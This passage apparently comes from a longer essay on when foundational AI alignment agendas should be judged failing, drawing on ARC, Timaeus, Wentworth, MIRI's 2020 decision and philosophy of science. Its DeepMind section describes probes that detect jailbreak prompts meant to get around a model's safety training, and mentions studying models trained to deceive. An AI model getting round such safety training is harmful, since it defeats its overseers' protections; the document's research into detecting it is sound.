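Seven of these promises had deadlines that have passed. On the public record, the researchers fully kept only one, the promise about random networks. Four of the seven came from developmental interpretability, mainly because Timaeus published more dates than anyone else. Turner's group set no deadlines, so it could not miss any. Counting missed deadlines would therefore penalise developmental interpretability for being the easiest agenda to check.

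### What each kind of milestone can show

Theorems are the easiest results to check but often the hardest to connect to a real network. For example, the proof about natural latents would be valid even if no AI ever learned one. In late 2022, ARC considered a similar objection, that its own plan was a "shell game" that moved the hard part of alignment into the subproblem of finding explanations. ARC answered that turning the problem into a well-defined search would be progress even if the search proved too slow.

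A failed proof is weak evidence against a bet because the statement may still be true, but a counterexample is much stronger evidence. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that ARC believes mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem as the computing budget grows, so one exception would refute the claim. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and a critic would have to show that no good estimate exists, not just that nobody has found one.

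Some theorems would reveal more than others. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman points out that an estimator for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, would also work for every network architecture. Such an estimator would nearly settle whether good explanations exist, but it would leave open whether anyone can find them.

Failures on toy systems are usually more informative than successes. A method that fails on a network small enough to study completely will probably fail on a large one too. There are exceptions, and a reader of the 2024 update to *The Plan* reported hearing that many interpretability techniques work better on larger language models. Another reader compared this to climbing equipment, which people should test on big cliffs if they mean to use it there, even if they never reach the top. A third was doubtful and expected larger models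 to be harder to interpret.

Researchers can also make a toy problem harder without making it much bigger. Neyman suggests random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and can in principle carry out any computation. Interesting structure is far more likely to arise by chance in these than in the random networks ARC has already handled. He thinks solving them might be major progress towards the general problem.

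In 2022 ARC proposed a toy problem that mathematicians had already solved. A simple test for prime numbers accepts every prime but can also accept some composite numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). ARC wanted to know whether a program could mechanically turn a test like this into one that distinguishes primes from these composites, much as a detector must distinguish a safe diamond from a faked picture of one. This would have made a good milestone, but ARC gave no date for it.

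A result on a real model is the most direct evidence of whether a bet is usable, but a method can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, as activation steering did. Comparing the method with its rivals helps to show whether the theory contributed. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports such a comparison, in which methods inspired by ARC's theory did worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce a rare output. ARC has since worked mostly on networks with random weights, so its milestones have become easier to check but further from the models people use.

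Products have the advantage that users don't care about the theory behind them. But a product can fail because of any of its parts, which is why the image editor was so uninformative. Wentworth and Lorell could have learned more by building two versions of the editor, one with natural latents and one with ordinary variables, and asking users which they preferred.

Wentworth predicted that the field would find a shared approach within about five years. That depended on what other people chose to work on, so the prediction's failure mostly reflects on his forecasting and is little evidence about whether natural abstractions exist. It does matter for his chances of success, because he had expected those people to help.

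### Who described failure in advance

Timaeus's founders set milestones best. Their July 2023 plan named four ways the agenda could fail, though it gave no thresholds. In 2022, ARC named its main technical risk and said it would move towards empirical work if a decisive solution were clearly impossible. It defined a decisive solution as a method with proven properties, under realistic assumptions, that removes the existing reasons to fear that AI will deliberately disempower people. Researchers can fall far short of such a solution without showing that one is impossible.

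ARC also listed what it might still gain if it could not find explanations for arbitrary models, including algorithms that work in practice and a precise goal for other interpretability researchers. These possible gains are a fair reason to try a risky project, but they also make the project harder to call a failure, since almost any serious attempt would produce at least one of them.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) described what success would look like but not failure. Its one condition for a large change of strategy was a shortage of time before human-level AI, which doesn't bear on whether the theory is right. He first named a warning sign in the 2022 update. The opening posts on shard theory listed open questions but no result that would refute the theory as a whole. Turner later said what would refute his claim about reward, but not the rest of the theory.

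### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose there are 1,000 research agendas like these and 100 of them rest on a sound bet, so each starts with a 10% chance. They all take a demanding test, which an agenda passes 80% of the time if its bet is sound and 30% of the time if not. Then 80 of the sound agendas pass, along with 270 of the other 900. The chance that an agenda which passed is sound is

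80 / (80 + 270) ≈ 23%

Of those that fail, 20 are sound and 630 are not, so a failure lowers the chance to about 3%.

Now suppose the test is easy, and agendas pass it 95% of the time if their bet is sound and 85% of the time if not. A pass raises the chance that the bet is sound only to 95 / (95 + 765), or about 11%. About nine passes on unrelated easy tests would count as much as one pass on the demanding test. But failing the easy test lowers the chance to about 4%, nearly as far as failing the demanding one. Easy milestones are therefore worth setting, mainly because researchers learn more from missing one than from meeting it.

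These percentages are invented. The 10% is not Christiano's estimate for ARC, which also includes the risk of running out of time. The useful part is asking how likely the same result would be if the bet were false. ARC succeeded on random networks, but this looks like an easy test of whether explanations of trained networks can be found, because the random networks had learned nothing. Wang and colleagues' prediction that induction heads would have a higher learning coefficient on code was a harder test because it could easily have been wrong, although it concerned one small model.

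A missed deadline is weak evidence against a research agenda, because researchers with good ideas miss deadlines too. If researchers miss 70% of their deadlines when their approach is sound and 90% when it is not, one miss lowers an initial 10% chance that the approach is sound to about 8%.

Silence can also be informative. Suppose a team drops half of its projects for unrelated reasons, such as money, and never publishes a failure on the demanding test. Outsiders will then hear nothing 60% of the time if the bet is sound and 85% of the time if it is not, so silence should lower their estimate that the bet is sound to about 7%. A reported failure would have lowered it to 3%. This is one reason it matters what happened to Timaeus's unpublished evaluation.

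### The case against early milestones

Wentworth has made the strongest case against judging alignment research by early measurements. In *The Plan* he compares the task to getting from medieval castles to skyscrapers. A builder who kept trying to make stone towers taller could have reported steady progress, but skyscrapers required better knowledge of materials and structures. Similarly, a researcher could invent a score for how modular a network is and fit a curve to it across many networks. Wentworth expects that to work well until someone builds a different kind of network.

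In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth uses the familiar story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners count the nails, the factory makes useless tiny ones, and when they weigh the output, it makes useless lumps of metal. Wentworth concludes that measures are dangerous when they are roughly right in familiar cases but badly wrong in others, because people trying to score well will find those other cases. If a measure is never wrong by more than five points, by contrast, the option that scores highest on it is at most ten points worse than the best one.

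ARC met this problem in its own mathematics, because an explanation could satisfy the first version of the matching sampling principle by simply stating the answer. ARC took about three years after its 2022 paper to find a benchmark it was willing to defend. If a funder had demanded a benchmark at the start, it might have got a worse one.

Some questions also can't be tested yet. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer says that the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what an AI should be aligned to, and that ARC won't be able to test techniques for it for years. Wentworth's image editor may show what can happen when researchers force a test too soon.

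These are arguments against setting targets, but researchers who can't yet set a target can still name a red flag. The builder in Wentworth's own example tests columns and beams under controlled conditions long before anyone needs a skyscraper. In 2021, Wentworth could have written that something was wrong with the theory, or with his approach to using it, if by the end of 2022 none of his algorithms could recover the energy of a simulated gas without being told to look for it. If he had then missed that mark, he could have continued, but he would have had to explain the miss, and readers could have judged his explanation.

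A red flag is useful only if it is specific, because researchers can explain away a vague one. Winer's warning about continued failure on toy examples is better than nothing, but he did not say how many examples ARC should solve or by when.

### Heilmeier's exams and registered reports

George Heilmeier, who directed the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, asked everyone who proposed a project the same set of questions, which DARPA still uses. Researchers explain, without jargon, what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in their approach and who would care if it worked. They also describe the risks, cost and time involved. Finally, they name the "mid-term and final exams" that will show whether the project is succeeding.

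Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether the questions lead to better research. DARPA's record isn't enough to tell, because the agency also gives its programme managers unusual freedom, and its most famous success, the computer network that grew into the internet, began operating in 1969, before Heilmeier arrived.

One of the agency's early programmes shows that researchers can meet a target by exploiting a gap in it and still produce something of lasting value. In 1971 the agency set out to build systems that could understand continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and an error rate below 10%. Dennis Klatt's 1977 review found that only one system, Harpy, had met the targets. It did so partly by accepting only a very restricted set of sentences, and the agency did not fund the follow-up that researchers had hoped for. Yet Harpy's way of searching through possible sentences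 became a standard technique in later speech recognition.

Registered reports address a different problem, which is that researchers can reinterpret or bury a disappointing result. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

The evidence for registered reports is better. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The gap may arise partly because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but 96% is probably too high to reflect how often psychologists' hypotheses are right.

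Fixing the plan in advance does not seem to make research dull. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. They rated the registered reports as clearly more rigorous and about equally novel and creative. The study was not a randomised trial, so the ratings may partly reflect better researchers preferring the format.

Registered reports suit experiments more than theory, because a mathematician still looking for the right definition has no method to register. Of the work in the four agendas, the maze study came closest to a registered report, since Turner's team collected predictions beforehand. But no outside referee reviewed the study, so none could withhold approval until the team defined what counted as a separate policy in the network.

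## When a foundational bet should be judged failing

Missed milestones are evidence against a bet, but its proponents still have to decide when to give it up. Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1960s and 1970s about whether any general rule could determine when a scientist should abandon a line of research.

### Lakatos and the missing deadline

Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging whole programmes of research instead of single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have agreed not to give up, which resembles a foundational bet, and a plan for choosing problems and dealing with awkward results. Lakatos called a programme progressive while it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating if it only explains facts after they are discovered by chance or by a rival programme. For example, followers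 of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the Earth at the centre, adjusted their theory afterwards to explain them.

One failed prediction can't end a programme, because its members can always blame some other assumption. Lakatos looked at what they change in response. A change is ad hoc if it predicts nothing new, if none of its new predictions has come true, or if it has nothing to do with the programme's plan.

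In early 2024, Timaeus began to speak of "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. The new term led to no new predictions, so the change was ad hoc by Lakatos's standard. Later that year, however, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues correctly predicted that induction heads would have a higher learning coefficient on computer code. This successful new prediction made the programme look progressive again, at least in small models.

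The verdict also depends on what counts as new. Timaeus's theory explains why some small transformers learn a general method and later switch to memorising, but other researchers had already observed this. Lakatos at first gave theories no credit for explaining known facts. He later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact counts if no rival theory predicts it and nobody designed the core theory to explain it. Einstein's explanation of a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit qualifies. Watanabe did not develop singular learning theory to explain transformers, so the switch to memorising may qualify too.

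In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard like Lakatos's has practical force only if it comes with a time limit, since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. He argued that any limit would be arbitrary, asking "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A funder who applied the standard strictly to Timaeus in February 2024 would have stopped the work before the successful prediction about code. But if the funder had waited for that prediction, there would be no obvious reason to be less patient with the next agenda.

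Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising the people in it. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided she does not deny its poor record. He wrote that it is rational to play a risky game but irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk". He wanted the scores of rival programmes recorded and displayed in public at all times.

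The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) compares Lakatos's standard to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them, and treats Feyerabend's objection as still unanswered. Lakatos did suggest sanctions, however. He wrote that journals should refuse papers that merely restate a degenerating programme's position or absorb contrary evidence by adjusting the language, and that research foundations should refuse to fund such work. A programme without money usually ends, but a foundation still has to decide when to refuse. Lakatos left that decision to common sense, guided by his standard and open to appeal.

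His rule about public scores is easier to apply. Wentworth missed his 2022 date for working algorithms but followed the rule by reporting the delay himself. Timaeus was also open about its change of wording, but it followed the rule less well with the evaluation it never published, because it has not said whether the idea worked.

### Laudan on accepting and pursuing

Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that scientists should accept the research tradition whose theories have solved the most important problems so far, but may have good reason to work on another that is improving faster. One of his examples was John Dalton's atomic theory, which in its early years explained less than its established rivals but was solving problems quickly. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Barbara von Eckardt criticises the rule that it is rational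 to pursue a tradition if it is progressing faster than all its rivals.

In *Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan also rejected the conclusion that science is neither progressive nor rational, calling it the "Feyerabend gambit". His own rule avoids Feyerabend's time limit because it compares programmes with each other as they stand, so nobody has to decide whether any of them has had long enough.

By Laudan's rule, nobody had reason in February 2024 to accept that singular learning theory explains how large networks develop. It was more reasonable to pursue the theory, because a small team had made quick progress on two small transformers. Laudan's rule therefore supports the work done then, even though Lakatos's standard counts against the change of wording.

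One difficulty is that an agenda starting from almost nothing can easily show a high rate of progress. Another is deciding which problems count. Dunja Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that a pursuit is rational only relative to a set of goals, which may be epistemic or practical. Timaeus had both kinds of goal. It made good progress towards understanding small networks and no visible progress towards safer frontier models, so whether its bet was failing depends on what its funders were paying for.

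In 2026, ARC decided to try to explain everything that happens inside a network. Lakatos would have preferred this change to Timaeus's, because ARC gave up an excuse and now makes stronger claims, although none of them has been confirmed for trained networks. Laudan's rule is less favourable to ARC than to Timaeus, because ARC has advanced quickly on random networks but has been stuck at a few hundred parameters on trained ones.

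Some disagreements about these agendas are smaller than they look. Eli Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, points out that "choosing" a theory is ambiguous, and distinguishes whether a theory is successful from whether it is worth pursuing. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, for example, did not contradict himself when he doubted that theories like Timaeus's would explain much but praised the team working on them.

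### MIRI's announcement in 2020

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had to decide whether their own research bet at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was failing. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by gradient descent. It kept most of this work private. At the end of that year, it said it aimed to hire about ten researchers over the next two years.

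In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but said it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, in its *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a problem or started from a flawed theory.

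Soares explained that MIRI stopped because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he expected human-level AI and how hard he thought alignment was. No single result prompted the decision. He thought it better to give up on slow work and look for something that could still succeed in time. MIRI also credited a change in working conditions. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived together in quiet rural places, where they got feedback on their ideas faster and changed course more often.

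MIRI had no replacement ready. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described the plan as a search for approaches with better odds. Some staff left because the institute was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the project or explored new ideas, and MIRI continued the separate theoretical work it already had under way.

In Laudan's terms, this was a decision about pursuit. Soares and several colleagues still had some hope for the underlying theory, but rescuing it would have taken time away from finding something better. Outsiders learned little from the failure, since they couldn't see the research and Soares couldn't identify the cause. They also had little warning, because the report of steady progress had come out only a year earlier.

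By January 2024 the institute had extended its pessimism to the whole field. MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, but saw a little hope in the growing public and political discussion of the risk. In the same update MIRI wrote that when one of its old strategies turns out to be wrong, it should "just ditch" the strategy and move on.

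### DeepMind tests its own tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up sparse autoencoders as a research priority in 2025 for a different reason. The team had invested heavily in them, but a simpler method did better. A sparse autoencoder divides a network's activations into parts called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept, but they can't check this directly because nobody has a list of the network's true concepts.

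Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a task that even people with no interest in interpretability would care about. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. Some requests contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

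They compared a linear probe, which learns a weight for every activation at one layer and adds up the weighted activations, with a detector that could use only a small number of the autoencoder's latents. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and innocent disguises that the detectors had not seen. They expected the linear probe to do well on familiar prompts and the latents to have the advantage on unfamiliar ones, because a detector limited to a few concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

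Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector using a single latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

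The autoencoders also seem to lose relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. It scored at most 0.0024 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039 after the autoencoder's extra training on chat.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing misleading clues in the training data. A latent for question marks separated the two sets of prompts very well, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar clues, which probably improved the linear probe too. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to the autoencoders, though the researchers thought they could have found the clues by other means.

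The team called these results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Other groups had meanwhile found that autoencoders did poorly at other detection tasks, at removing knowledge from a model and at steering. The team reasoned that one failure could mean it had picked an unsuitable task, but that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

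Not all of this evidence was independent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported one of the negative results, and two of its authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study. But one would expect these researchers to be biased in favor of autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and describes how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

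DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. It turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason before they answer. The team said it might return to the basic research if there were an important and tractable line of work, or significant progress on the autoencoders' main faults.

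In hindsight, the team was unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten a linear probe, because harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts. Their test was therefore a better guide to whether the tool was useful than to whether networks contain the kind of concepts it is meant to find.

Later evidence supports their decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Measuring progress by how well autoencoders reconstruct their input would therefore have overstated it. Laudan's rule could mislead in a similar way, because a programme can make rapid progress on the wrong problem.

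A similar comparison would be possible for most of the four agendas. Turner made one when he tested steering against prompting on Gemini, and he accepted the result. A comparison is harder for natural abstractions because Wentworth and Lorell have no current method to test.

### Continuing at low odds

A bet that will probably fail can still be worth making. Christiano gives ARC's most ambitious goals roughly a 10% chance of success, but if advanced AI threatens everyone's life, a small reduction in the risk can be worth more than a researcher's whole career.

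The enormous stakes are a good reason for someone to work on alignment, but they don't help in choosing between agendas because they are the same for all of them. They can even be used to defend a bad agenda, since almost any probability of success above zero looks sufficient when the stakes are high enough. An agenda should be judged by how much more a researcher would reduce the risk by working on it than by doing the best available alternative.

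Proponents may answer that there are few alternatives. Lakatos's view partly supports them. He thought a programme should be shelved when a rival overtakes it, so a poor programme with no rival may still be the best one. But MIRI stopped even though it was pessimistic about nearly every other proposal in the field. Soares's reason applies beyond MIRI, since people who are busy with a failing project have less time to look for a new one. The lack of alternatives may therefore be partly a result of staying.

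By-products are another reason to continue an agenda, but only if researchers would have been slower to find them by looking directly. Turner's team developed activation steering while looking for shards, and ARC could produce a useful method for estimating rare failures without explaining a whole network. DeepMind's team applied this test to its autoencoders. These had exposed faults in the team's data, but Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults with simpler methods.

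The best argument for ARC is probably that it is a backup. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, the middle of Christiano's range, and a backup would succeed in 10% of those cases. The backup would be needed and work in 2.5% of all cases, which is a lot for five researchers. This assumes the backup is as likely to work when existing methods fail as when they don't. If they fail because networks are harder to understand than people expected, ARC's explanations will probably be harder to find too, and the 2.5% should be lower.

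The natural abstractions agenda is harder to defend as a backup, because Wentworth regards theory as the main route. It therefore has to be judged against other main routes, and its missed practical milestones matter more than they would for a backup.

### Talent and the pull of past choices

This research often takes little money by AI standards, but few researchers can do the mathematics, and most of them could do other useful work. Christiano regards this as the main argument against his own project. Years spent on one theory may also leave researchers with skills that don't transfer, as the departures from MIRI suggest.

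Founders may be slow to notice these drawbacks. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played the financial vice-president of a company. Half of them decided which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and the others were told that someone else had decided. All of them then saw how the chosen division had performed over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two.

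Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, where someone else had made the choice or the results were good, the division that had received the first grant got between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Neither bad results nor having made the choice raised the amount much on its own.

The students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, so some of the extra money may reflect a reasonable belief that it would recover. The experiment also can't show that giving more was a mistake, because the divisions were imaginary. Running an imaginary company for an afternoon is also very different from leading a research programme for years. Still, Staw's result gives outsiders a reason to discount a founder's optimism after a setback more than the same optimism from someone who joined later.

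The idea of escalating commitment is less useful for judging any particular founder. When ARC abandons a method and starts on a harder version of the same goal, it could be escalating its commitment, or it could have learned something. It is a little reassuring that Christiano chose to come back after leaving ARC, when he could have worked on something else, but he was returning to his own idea. MIRI's leaders and DeepMind's team also show that people can stop what they started. DeepMind's team had trained and released a large public collection of autoencoders before it announced that they were no longer worth prioritizing.

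### What short timelines imply

Researchers have used the possibility that very capable AI will arrive soon as a reason both to stop and to continue theoretical work. Soares used it as a reason to stop, since a theory that needs eight more years won't be ready in time if only four are left, whether or not it is true. Wentworth's 2021 plan made a similar exception for very short timelines.

A short deadline also makes it harder to start again. A group that has spent five years on a theory may have a better chance of finishing it than of developing another, and Christiano returned to ARC partly because he thought there was still time for its work to matter. AI may also speed up the research. Language models wrote the 2026 proof about natural latents after Wentworth and Lorell's own proof had failed, and Resolution is counting on similar help with much larger problems.

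These arguments depend on how long the remaining work will take, which researchers in these agendas have mostly been poor at predicting. MIRI's way of using a deadline seems safer, because it requires judging only whether the present pace would be fast enough. The hope that AI will speed up the work needs its own evidence. One proof that a computer can check is encouraging, but a proof checker doesn't help with deciding what to prove, which has usually been the harder part of these agendas.

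### Who is placed to judge

Founders understand an agenda best and have the most to lose by ending it. At MIRI and DeepMind, insiders judged their own agendas, and probably had to, since nobody outside MIRI could see most of its research. DeepMind's team published a comparison that other researchers could criticise or repeat, so outsiders had to take less on trust than they did at MIRI, where Soares could report only that he had lost hope.

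People who leave an agenda have inside knowledge and fewer reasons to protect it. But they are not a representative sample, because people who doubt a plan are more likely to leave, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Matolcsi's objections are more useful than his estimate of the odds because they were specific enough for ARC to answer some and change its plans in response to others.

Outside reviewers are most reliable when the question is narrow. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found an error in the 2025 proof about natural latents, and their opinion of the agenda had no bearing on whether the proof was wrong. Chan, Lang and Jenner addressed a much broader question in their 2023 review and had no way to settle whether Wentworth could fill the gaps they found.

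Funders can end a programme, as Lakatos wanted, but they often know less than the researchers they would overrule. They also don't always withdraw support when a project fails. In the year MIRI announced that its main project had failed, it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others, though it held off on a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans. Supporting a capable group between projects can be sensible, and it encourages honesty, because researchers who expect to lose their funding if they admit failure have a strong reason not to admit it.

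A funder could guarantee support for the people working on an agenda for some time, while making the agenda's future depend on a result named in advance. An outside mathematician or engineer could then check that result without judging the whole theory. Most of Resolution's grant is guaranteed, but none of the conditions Resolution has described for the rest is a research result.
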